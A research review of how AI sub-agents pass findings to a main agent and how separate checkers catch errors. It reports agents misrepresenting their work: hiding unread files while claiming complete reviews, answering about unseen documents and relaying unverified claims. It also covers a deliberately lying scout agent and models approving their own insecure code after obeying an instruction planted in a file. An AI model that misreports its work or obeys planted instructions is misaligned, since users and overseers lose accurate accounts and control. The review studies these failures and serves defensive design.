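The study also measured "error amplification" in two ways, with very different results. The first measure estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on execution traces, the full records of what the agents wrote and did. Independent agents score 17.2 on this measure and a centralised team scores 4.4, compared with 1 for a single agent. The second measure is a team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent agents failed at 63.0% of all tasks and single agents at 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18.

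So the 17.2 figure doesn't mean independent agents give seventeen times as many wrong answers. The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 fits the idea that a main agent stops some mistakes by comparing reports before using them. But the trace measure had no significant effect of its own on success in the fitted equation, so it is a poor guide to how often a user will get a bad result.

### What a summary can't contain

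Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well as a team with the same budget. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team writes from C. The mutual information I(Y; C), which is never negative, measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y.

The information that C and M together give about Y can be added up in either order:

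I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M)

The term I(Y; M | C) is what the messages add for someone who already has the context. If the agents wrote the messages from the context alone, this is zero, so

I(Y; C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M) ≥ I(Y; M)

This result is the data-processing inequality. A summary can't hold more information about the answer than its source does. Anyone who has the documents could write the summary and use it as its reader would, so the best possible use of the documents is at least as good as the best use of the summary.

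Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams on questions whose answers depend on several connected facts. Both had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. With 1,000 tokens, single agents were right 41.8% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for teams that split the question into parallel subtasks, the arrangement most like a main agent with sub-agents. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6% and 39.9%, and other kinds of team, such as debaters, had almost caught up with the single agent. Teams did clearly better only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

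The questions that only one side got right help explain the difference. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, a team of agents working in sequence considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates as the single agent did. This breadth let the team correctly answer 72 questions that the single agent got wrong. But the single agent kept closer to the question and correctly answered 124 that the team missed. In 23 of those, the team had written down the correct answer along the way and then lost it.

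### Where the argument stops

The inequality compares the best possible use of the documents with the best possible use of the summary. A real model may use a long context badly, in which case it is in effect working from a damaged copy of C. A good summary can be more useful than that damaged copy without contradicting the inequality.

Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70%, a team of agents working in sequence was clearly better. Masking tokens produced a similar reversal. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on related topics, the single agent's lead shrank but did not disappear. This last case seems closest to what an agent's context window contains after a long search. The experiments therefore show that the advantage can reverse, but not that ordinary clutter is enough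 to reverse it.

The argument also fails if a sub-agent brings back new information. Tran and Kiela's agents had no tools and could only reason about what they already had. A sub-agent that opens a web page returns information that was not in the main agent's context, so I(Y; M | C) may be greater than zero. But a single agent could open the page too, so a fair comparison would give it time to read the same pages. The inequality would then favour the single agent again, unless reading them all had crowded its context window.

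### More agents, more samples or more thinking

A team also gets more attempts at a question, and extra attempts help even when the agents never communicate. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) distinguishes three ways to use extra computation: more samples, more thinking and more agents. With more samples, a model answers the same question several times and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, chooses the answer. With more thinking, one agent reasons for longer. A system counts as using more agents only if one agent reads what another has written.

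Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies this to earlier results from 14 combinations of models and tests. On average, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote over five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time, and the five agents were right 71.5% of the time after debating. The extra samples raised the score, and debate lowered it by about three percentage points. Comparing only the single attempt with the result after debate would make debate appear to add 4.5 points.

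A team's advantage over a single attempt often disappears when the team is compared with repeated sampling instead. Across nine published studies, 123 comparisons showed a team beating a single attempt and also reported a result for repeated sampling. The team's advantage disappeared against the repeated samples in 53 of them.

Most of these results concern debates among equals who all see the same question, which isn't how sub-agents gather information. *PACE* is more directly relevant because it proves that if all the agents have the same evidence, their messages can't add any information about the answer, although they may help the agents reason about it. Sub-agents that read different documents can add information because they have different evidence, and a vote among agents that haven't read the documents can't replace them.

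Agents with different evidence may not combine it properly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each debating agent a different part of the evidence, the agents scored worse than random guessing among four options. The pieces may also be useless on their own. If three people each see one flipped coin and need to work out whether the number of heads is odd, one or two coins give no clue, but all three give the answer. A sub-agent that holds one such piece can't tell that it is worth reporting.

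### Three facts in three documents

Suppose a tenant asks whether she ended her lease properly. The answer depends on three facts in three long documents. The lease specifies the address where she must send notice, an email in her correspondence shows where she sent it, and her bank records show when she stopped paying rent.

Suppose three sub-agents read one document each, and each has a 0.95 chance of reporting the one fact needed from its document. If these chances are independent, all three facts reach the main agent with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86. Now suppose a single agent reads all three documents in one long context and notices each fact with probability 0.90, again independently. It finds all three with probability 0.90³, or about 0.73. The sub-agents do better in this example, but small changes in the probabilities can reverse the result.

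| What changes | Sub-agents find all three | Single agent finds all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| The documents are short, so the single agent notices each fact with probability 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| The reports are too brief and keep each fact with probability only 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| The single agent reads everything twice | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| One sub-agent can't tell that its fact matters, and includes it with probability 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

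If every fact is equally easy to find, the sub-agents do better whenever a report is more likely to include a fact than a single agent is to find it in a long context. The more facts a question needs, the more this difference matters. With ten facts and the original probabilities, the sub-agents find everything 60% of the time and the single agent 35%.

A designer on a budget should first compare sub-agents with a single agent that reads twice, because sub-agents usually cost more and the same money could fund the second reading. The 0.97 figure is correct only if the second reading is independent of the first. The same model may well miss the same sentence again, which would make the true figure lower, perhaps low enough for the sub-agents to do better.

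The case in the last row is the hardest to guard against. The sub-agent that reads the tenant's correspondence hasn't seen the lease, so it may report that she gave notice on 3 May but leave out the address, which looks trivial. The other two facts both reach the main agent with probability 0.95², or about 0.90, so the single agent does better if the chance that the address is reported falls below about 0.81. A main agent that reads the lease first can tell the sub-agent to look for the address, but then the lease and the correspondence can't be read at the same time. The main agent can instead have sub-agents read both at once and return to the email afterwards, provided it realises from their reports that something is missing.

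## How do mistakes enter and spread through sub-agents' reports?

In the tenant's case, one sub-agent left an address out of its report because nothing in its instructions showed that the address mattered. Mistakes can also enter when the main agent asks for the wrong thing, when a sub-agent invents a finding or hides a gap, or when an agent leaves out doubts while summarising another's report. Each successive agent sees less of the original evidence, so a mistake gets harder to spot as it is passed on.

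### A wrong guess in the instruction

Anthropic's research system suffered from instructions that were too brief. Instructions can also contain too much, if the main agent adds details it has only guessed. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested delegation on questions that split easily into separate items, such as the release years of five books. In one set-up, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, the main agent couldn't search and had to send each item to a sub-agent running the same model.

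When the models could have learned the facts in training, the single agent and the delegating system both averaged 77% correct. For newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the delegating system 66%. Delegation hurt GPT-5 the most, reducing its accuracy on national growth rates for 2025 from 89% to 35%. But Qwen3-30B, an open model, did better with compulsory delegation in six of eight comparisons.

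Some of the loss comes from the instructions given to sub-agents. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told its sub-agent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The sub-agent answered 2015, which was right for the song but not for the novel. When GPT-5 was required to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it named the right kind 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for new ones.

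A single agent also makes wrong guesses in its searches, but it knows what the user asked and can drop a guess when the results don't fit. A sub-agent receives the guess as part of its task. GPT-5 asked another sub-agent for the release year of a film called *The Calamity Club*. The real *Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel, appeared three times in the sub-agent's search results. The sub-agent still guessed 1913, and the main agent gave the user that year.

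The main agent can also wrongly assume that a sub-agent has the material it needs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure "deficient theory of mind", in which one agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another knows, wants or will do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes agents asking others to analyse documents that only the asking agent had. Some of the agents that received these requests pointed out the problem, but others answered using assumptions they drew from the request and didn't mention that they had never seen the document.

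### Gaps that the report doesn't mention

Shekkizhar and colleagues studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own files and worked for a different person or organisation. Some agents had opposing interests, which sub-agents normally don't, but in the legal tasks a lead agent coordinated cooperative specialists, much as a main agent does. One lead agent wrote that it had not reviewed an expert's report because the report was "not provided", but the report was in the files of a specialist it had never contacted. Lead agents also often filed their work before the agents they had contacted replied, more so in larger teams.

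Sub-agents' reports can also leave out failed searches. In the experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues, websites sometimes blocked agents from opening pages. Single agents answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under compulsory delegation. A plausible reason is that a single agent receives the refusal directly and can try another site, while a main agent receives that information only if the sub-agent reports it. However, the affected items may not have been equally hard in both set-ups. In one run, a sub-agent didn't report that it couldn't open a World Bank page, so the main agent kept sending requests that ran into the same block.

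A sub-agent may report work it didn't do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models large sets of files to review and compared their final reports with records of which files the models had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't disclose that it had left files unread.

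They then ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring sub-agents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half. Sub-agents made the system more likely to cover every file. But when a review with sub-agents was incomplete, the final report hid this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Among the Claude models, incomplete reviews were more often misleading with sub-agents than without.

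These claims matter because readers rely on them. In the main experiment, runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. The tasks were deliberately large and demanding, so the rates may be lower in everyday work. But the test was lenient, because reading one distinctive line of a file counted as opening it.

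### How doubts and restrictions disappear

Suppose the searcher in the payments case reports that a late reply from the card company is probably the cause, and that it hasn't looked at the subscriptions code. The main agent then tells the next agent only that a late reply is the cause. Nobody has added a false fact, but the next agent has no reason to look at subscriptions.

One step can produce an uncertain answer that the next step treats as settled. In *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, Mishra (2026) calls this a "confidence inflation cascade". *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real case in which a chain of agents had to estimate a probability, and the later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

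Summaries lose restrictions too. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) reports that handoffs tend to keep the facts the next agent needs and drop the short phrases that limit their use, such as "for the scheduler only". An agent that receives a customer's phone number without that phrase may put the number in a report. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines how the wording of a handoff can weaken a rule. Shortening the message can turn an order to stop into a caveat. If a plan and deadline come before the order, the next agent may treat the order as an adjustment to work already under way. Mentioning a similar case that was approved can make this one look approved too.

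Agents lose more detail when they summarise one another's summaries. If each summary independently keeps a detail with probability 0.9, the detail survives five in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the fifth agent writes its summary from the original record, the probability is 0.9. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested this change on chains of agents that had to work out knowledge and pass it on. Writing each summary from the original record removed the loss caused by summarising summaries, which was most of the total.

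### Taking the report as fact

A main agent could catch many of these mistakes by opening a source that a report relies on. In all their runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent opening a source on its own initiative to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent received quotations from another agent and wrote "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the outlets. Much of the analysis relied on automated tagging, which may have missed some checks. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so the problem isn't limited to older ones. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

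Noticing a problem isn't always enough either. A shopping agent saw a merchant's claim that an item would be back in stock in 18 days, but also saw a warehouse list showing units available. It noted the contradiction and still gave up on the purchase.

Main agents also sometimes reject correct reports. In one run of *Lost in Delegation*, a sub-agent correctly dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016. The main agent misremembered the year as 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Such challenges were rare, following at most 0.3% of correct answers. Main agents more often sent out the same question again, after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones.

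### An early map of the failures

In 2025 Cemri and colleagues published MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, to sort failures like these. As Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) recount in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, annotators read records of seven multi-agent systems working on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 ways to fail. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 would be perfect agreement. One breakdown divides the failures they found into three categories:

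| Category | Approximate share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 42% | Unclear roles, no rule for when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Lost information, conflicting assumptions |
| Verification and ending the task | 21% | Accepting wrong work, stopping too early |

These figures are shares of failures, so they don't measure how likely a given run is to fail. They also come from systems that are now old. Still, they suggest that most failures began before anyone checked the work.

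Later studies make checking look more important than its 21% share suggests. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to three newer models and looked for the failures that best separated unsuccessful runs from successful ones. The largest gap was in "incorrect verification", which means approving a wrong output. This occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Some of that gap is inevitable, since a run that ends in a wrong answer probably contains an error the system failed to catch.

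Shekkizhar and colleagues add failures that MAST doesn't cover, because it assumes that the agents are on one team. For example, the final record may no longer show whose instruction authorised an action. They also found that scoring only the finished work can hide problems, since a lead agent may score well by writing a long document from its own files without consulting anyone.

### One scout that lies

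Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on how well an agent copes with false reports. A "listener" agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. It can't see the routes and relies on four scouts, which are scripted programs. Each scout reports on part of the situation, such as the speed of one route, and their areas partly overlap. One scout gives false reports at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. The listener isn't told that any source might be unreliable.

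The overlap makes the lying scout detectable, because its false reports will eventually contradict honest ones. Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies, one that averages all the reports and one that drops a scout once two others have contradicted it. As the lying scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept its accuracy on the route decisions near 0.85, while the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Newer models generally did better.

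A real sub-agent rarely tries to deceive the main agent, but one that keeps inventing findings has much the same effect. The main agent's task was easier in the experiment than in real use in one respect, because the other three scouts were always honest. If sub-agents share a mistake, their reports agree and the main agent has no contradiction to notice.

### Decisive facts held by one agent each

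In a second experiment, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and voted for one. The evidence they all shared favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and together these showed that the other option was better. Anthropic ran 400 of these episodes for each model.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. Most of that range is no better than guessing, since four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option at least three votes about 31% of the time (5 in 16). A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the decision itself was easy. The groups failed because agents didn't share what only they knew, or didn't give enough weight to what others shared.

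These agents were equals, with none in charge. A main agent that asked each of them for its unusual facts might do better, but it would still have to recognise those facts as decisive when most of what it had read supported a different conclusion.

### Why more suspicion isn't the answer

An agent that discounts any report at odds with the rest will do well against the lying scout, but in the second experiment it will ignore the one agent with the decisive fact. A more trusting agent will listen to that agent but will also believe the scout. Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust works in both cases, and points out that people rely on arrangements such as reputation and courts, which treat sources differently according to their record and interests.

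A main agent could tell the two cases apart by checking whether other agents have seen what the report describes. The lying scout contradicts others about something they have also seen. In the second experiment, nobody else has seen what the lone agent adds, so the fact that they don't mention it is hardly evidence against it.

Suppose three sub-agents report that a house has a good price, good schools and a large garden, and a fourth reports that a survey found subsidence. Say the main agent started with a 20% estimate for subsidence, and that the fourth sub-agent would report it 90% of the time if it were there. If this sub-agent reports subsidence wrongly only 5% of the time, the probability is now

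0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82

If it does so 30% of the time, the probability is only about 0.43. The three favourable reports don't affect this calculation because they are about other things. The probability depends on how reliable the fourth sub-agent is on this point, and the main agent can avoid guessing at that by opening the survey.

### Handoffs that the main agent can check

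For the main agent to open the survey, the report has to say where it is. A useful handoff therefore includes more than the conclusion. In the payments case, the searcher's report could have these parts:

| Part of the report | Example | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request, word for word | "Customers are sometimes charged twice" | A wrong guess in the instruction |
| Each finding with its exact source | The program resends the charge, with file name and line number | An invented finding |
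| What the sub-agent opened, and what failed | Forty files, none of them for subscriptions | A false claim of completeness |
| How sure it is, and why | Probable, but not reproduced in a test | Lost doubt |
| Restrictions, word for word | "Do not charge real cards" | A weakened rule |

The full record can stay in a file, so the main agent doesn't have to read it all. The agent can open the relevant lines when a claim matters and write later summaries from the record.

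Asking sub-agents to fill in such a form may not help much by itself. When Stojanovska and colleagues told sub-agents to report failed searches, the gains were limited. The third row is easier to make reliable, because the harness already has a record of which files each agent opened. Smyth and colleagues used this kind of record to measure what agents had read, without asking a model to judge it. A harness could run the same check during a job and attach a list of unread files to the report.

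Stated confidence is weaker evidence. One of Mishra's detectors looked only for suspicious rises in the model's confidence, and on its own it caught 38% of planted errors. It caught some errors that other detectors missed, so it may be useful as an extra signal.

When two sub-agents investigate the same question, the main agent has a chance to notice contradictions between their reports. Assigning everything twice would take about twice as much work, so it makes sense to use a second sub-agent only for claims that the answer depends on. The second sub-agent should also start from a different source if possible.

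A sub-agent could also ask for what it needs, but models often don't. In one study that Albayaydh and colleagues review, models tended to make up missing details instead of asking the user for them. Yan saw a similar problem at Cognition when a cheaper model consulted a stronger one. If the cheaper model hadn't opened an important file, the stronger one would often respond with theories about the file. Yan's team wanted the stronger model to tell the cheaper one to read the file and ask again.

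The team also found it best to give the stronger model the whole conversation and a broad question such as "what should I do?", because the cheaper model often couldn't identify what was relevant. This gives up most of the saving from a separate context window. The first cheaper model they tried, SWE-1.5, still wasn't good enough at choosing when to seek help or what question to send. Yan reports gains when Claude and GPT models consulted each other on the hardest problems, but gives no figures.

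### Checking claims against a separate source

Mishra's study, published in June 2026, tests CHARM, a more systematic remedy for systems that look up documents and reason from them in five stages, from forming a query to writing the answer. An early error can be hard to see later because each stage follows logically from the one before. When Mishra asked the model to review its own final answer, it detected only 12.8% of the planted errors.

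CHARM checks the work between stages. One detector tests whether a stage's output follows from the documents that the system retrieved, another looks for drift in meaning between stages, and the third is the confidence detector. Each gives a score from 0 to 1, and CHARM stops the work if

0.4 × evidence + 0.4 × drift + 0.2 × confidence ≥ 0.55

No detector can raise the alarm alone, since the most that any one of them can contribute is 0.4.

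In tests with GPT-4o, CHARM caught 89.4% of planted errors within one stage of their entry and raised false alarms on 5.3% of clean runs. Whether that is good enough depends on how common such errors are. If they occurred in one run in ten, 1,000 runs would produce about 89 correct alarms and 48 false ones, so roughly a third of the alarms would be false.

Comparing a claim with the retrieved documents doesn't help much if the documents are wrong. For serious cases, CHARM therefore calls a separate verifier that runs on a different model and consults its own fixed copy of Wikipedia. The verifier starts with only the original question and the claim in its context. This step resolved 95.2% of the detected errors it handled, with about twice the computation. The approach needs a trustworthy second source, which is easier to find for encyclopaedia questions than for questions about, say, a company's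 private contracts.

Planted errors are also easier to study than natural ones. When Mishra added three plausible but false documents alongside each correct one, CHARM's detection rate fell to 84.1% and its false alarm rate rose to 7.8%. In a small pilot with 50 wrong answers that arose naturally, CHARM flagged 38, and Mishra confirmed that an early error had spread in 34 of those. The pilot included no correct answers, so it did not measure false alarms. In the 12 cases that CHARM missed, the error first appeared when the model wrote the final answer, after the last check between stages.

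## Does a separate checker find errors that an agent misses in its own work?

In Mishra's test, a model reviewing its own final answer missed most of the planted errors. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) had already found that models couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

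A model may miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, in which case a second copy of the same model will probably miss it too. But the conversation in which the model made the error may also keep it from noticing, and then a fresh context could help. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, cites evidence that the conversation can have this effect. Tsui tested 14 open models and found that they often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors when the text seemed to come from someone else.

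### Going easy on its own actions

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the same piece of work twice. The work appeared once in a user's message at the start of a new conversation, and once in the model's own earlier reply.

In the main coding test, GPT-5 wrote fixes for software bugs and rated how likely each one was to be correct. Automatic tests showed which fixes worked. Khullar and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen working fix got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one (a measure called AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing). AUROC was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated its fix in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in a follow-up message, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in one reply. Most of the drop came from higher ratings of fixes that failed.

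The bias also affected safety judgments. In one setting, models were five times more likely to approve insecure code that they had written after obeying an instruction planted in a file. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of an email that leaked confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the email was its own action.

Telling the model who wrote the work usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10. More reasoning didn't consistently help. The position of the work in the conversation mattered most, mainly when the model had written the work itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, the figure was 0.99 even if the fixes appeared as Claude's own earlier replies. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on examples written by another model could therefore miss the problem completely.

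Copying the work into a new conversation mostly avoids this bias, and a checker with a fresh context already sees the work this way. Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks, though, and didn't study long sessions with many steps.

### When agents test their own work

A coding agent can get outside feedback by running its program. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, examined how much this helps ten agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with an automatic grader. For each run, they used language models to find the moment when the agent first had a complete solution, then rebuilt the files as they were at that moment and ran the grader on them. This showed whether the solution was already right before the agent began checking it.

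The agents checked their first solution in 99.5% of runs, so they didn't need to be reminded to check. When a check reported an error, it was correct 93% of the time. But the checks detected only 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49% of the errors they detected.

Passing the agent's own check was weak evidence that a solution was right. Only 52% of the solutions that passed were right, even though right solutions passed 90% of the time, because most first solutions were wrong. The published averages imply that roughly 31 of every 100 first solutions were right, and about 28 of those would pass. The agent's checks miss 39% of the 69 wrong ones, so about 27 of those would also pass.

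Self-checking is still worth doing. The agents' accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between their first complete solution and their final one. A separate checker has to find the errors that remain after self-checking.

### Seventeen designs compared

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of adding checks to a coding agent. The designs intervene at four points:

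- Before the agent starts, the harness adds an instruction to run the finished work and look at the result.
- While the agent works, the harness sends reminders to test recent changes.
- When the agent tries to finish, the harness sends it back to check its own work.
- Before the harness accepts the work, a separate checker examines it in a fresh context and reports what is wrong.

The separate checker gets the task description and access to the live files, and can run its own tests. Its instructions forbid it to change the work, so this is a single-writer design. If it objects, the coding agent gets its findings and makes the repairs.

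Zhang and colleagues tested every design with seven coding models on 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. They set each model to attempt each task three times. Without added checks, the models averaged 55.1% on Terminal-Bench and 70.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the average change in percentage points and the total cost as a multiple of the cost without added checks.

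| Point of intervention | Designs | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instruction | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Self-check at the end | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 if the harness rejects the work | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 if the harness rejects the work |
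| Separate checker | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

The best separate checker clearly beat the best self-check on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the two were almost level, at +6.6 for the separate checker and +6.2 for the self-check, but the self-check cost about 50% more than no check.

In the most effective self-checks, the harness always sent the agent a message saying that an automated check had found the task incomplete, even when nothing was wrong. When this message appeared to come from the user, agents typically took another 12 to 19 steps and changed files in 86% to 96% of runs. A separate checker can instead approve the work, and then the expensive coding agent does nothing more. The checker in this study also cost between a quarter and a sixth as much per token as the most expensive coding models.

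Results varied widely around these averages, both between models and between tests. One checker design raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's score by 17.2 points on SWE-bench Verified but lowered it by 1.2 on Terminal-Bench. In a third test, people compared finished games, animations and other visual work without knowing which version had been checked. With one of the four checker designs, they preferred the checked work by a net 21.2 percentage points on average. A single model, Qwen3.8-Max, raised that average with a preference of 82.8 points, while the other six models had between 7.6 and 12.9.

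### A minus sign that nobody had tested

A Terminal-Bench task shows how a checker can help. Qwen3.7-Max had to translate an old accounting program from COBOL to Python so that it produced exactly the same files as the original. In a run without a checker, the agent tested one valid transaction and one invalid one, found that the results matched, and declared success, but the grader failed its work.

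In a run with a checker, the agent also declared it was done. The checker then tried a transaction that took an account's balance below zero. The COBOL program stores a balance as ten digits with no room for a sign, so it drops the minus. The Python version wrote the minus, which made the file 103 characters long instead of 102 and broke the format. The agent reproduced the difference and changed how the Python version wrote numbers. It then ran three transactions through both programs with identical results, and the Python version passed this time.

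The coding agent was able to make the repair as soon as it had the failing case. The checker helped by running an input the agent hadn't tried and passing on a result the agent could reproduce.

An agent can sometimes find a missed case without a separate checker. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to find dates in log lines that also contained an internet address. Its search pattern missed dates that came before the address. In one run, a checker exposed this by testing such a line. In a different run, the harness rejected the work without giving a reason, and the agent thought of the same test itself.

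Even when a checker finds an error, the coding agent may not have time to fix it. In a third task, a checker correctly reported that a program didn't finish cleaning up after a user cancelled it, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent fixed the problem.

### Paying for more checks

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of checking rounds and the number of checkers on Terminal-Bench. In each additional round, a checker looks at the work again after a repair. When there are several checkers, they examine the same work in separate contexts, and the agent then gets all their objections together.

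| Checking | Accuracy | Total cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One checker, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One checker, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One checker, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Two checkers, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four checkers, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

Most of the gain from extra rounds came from the second round. Using four checkers worked nearly as well as running four rounds and cost about a fifth less, because the coding agent had to resume work only once. Results again differed by model, with a second round raising Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowering Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. How large these gains can get depends on whether the extra checks catch different errors, which the next section covers.

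### Is it the separation that helps?

The study can't show why the separate checker did better. Qwen3.7-Plus did all the separate checking, and none of the seven coding agents used that model. The separate checker therefore differed from a self-checking agent in at least three ways: it had a fresh context, it was a different model, and its instructions were much longer and stricter. Those instructions listed "boundary inputs" among common blind spots, which the self-check instructions didn't mention, and this hint may have led the checker to the negative balance. The task sets were also small, and Zhang and colleagues chose tasks partly by how the agents had done on them without checks.

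Song's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a fresh context, because Claude Opus 4.6 did all the reviewing. It reviewed a total of 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its reported errors that matched a planted one. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session 27.1%, and a second review in the original session 21.7%.

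The fresh session did better than reviewing twice in the same session, but its small lead over a single self-review could easily be chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage. Song later excluded one set of self-reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so it was uncertain whether a model had produced them. In every condition, reviews found less than 30% of the planted errors on average, so a fresh context alone didn't make a good checker.

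### Checking before an action

Most of these checks come after the work, when it may be too late. An agent that has cancelled the wrong flight can't undo this by revising its answer. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) puts a checker between a customer-service agent and any tool that makes changes such as booking, cancelling or sending a voucher. The agent can look things up freely, but when it tries to change something, the harness pauses the action and calls the checker. The checker reads the company's rules and the conversation, then marks each requirement as met or not met. If it blocks the action, it sends the agent a short explanation, for example that the customer hasn't yet confirmed the booking.

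Kang and colleagues tested a separate checker on 50 simulated airline tasks, using the same model as agent and checker. They ran each task four times and counted it as solved only if all four attempts succeeded. Adding the checker raised the share of tasks solved from 46% to 58% with GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In one experiment, GPT-5.4 reviewed each of its own pending actions, using the same rules and checklist as the separate checker. This is a fairer test of separation than most, because the model stayed the same.

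| GPT-5.4 on the airline tasks | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks where the agent should refuse | 26 tasks where it should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| Self-check | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Separate checker | 29 | 24 | 5 |

The separate checker stopped every forbidden action in the refusal tasks, but it didn't help the agent complete more of the permitted ones. The two kinds of check differed by only four tasks, with one model. In the other two areas that Kang and colleagues tested, retail and telecoms, the separate checker added just one solved task out of 114 in each. Checks on tool calls also miss promises, because an agent can tell a customer that a refund is coming without calling any tool.

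### What should a checker see?

Some of Zhang and colleagues' checkers saw only the task and the agent's changes. Others also saw the agent's full record, including its reasoning and the commands it had run. In the coding tests, half of the checkers started from the task's requirements, and half were also told to treat the agent's claims as hypotheses to disprove. In the visual test, all of the checkers worked from the claims, and some had to look at the result on screen before giving a verdict.

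| Improvement over no check, in percentage points | Task and changes | Full record as well |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, starting from requirements | +6.9 | +9.5 |
| Terminal-Bench, testing claims | +5.9 | +8.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, starting from requirements | +6.6 | +3.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, testing claims | +5.1 | +6.1 |
| Visual work | +21.2 | +13.2 |
| Visual work, with viewing required | +23.8 | +21.6 |

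Giving the checker the full record helped on Terminal-Bench, had mixed effects on SWE-bench Verified and made the checker less useful for visual work. It also raised the checker's cost by 29% to 43% on the two coding tests. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the checker the task and the changes by default.

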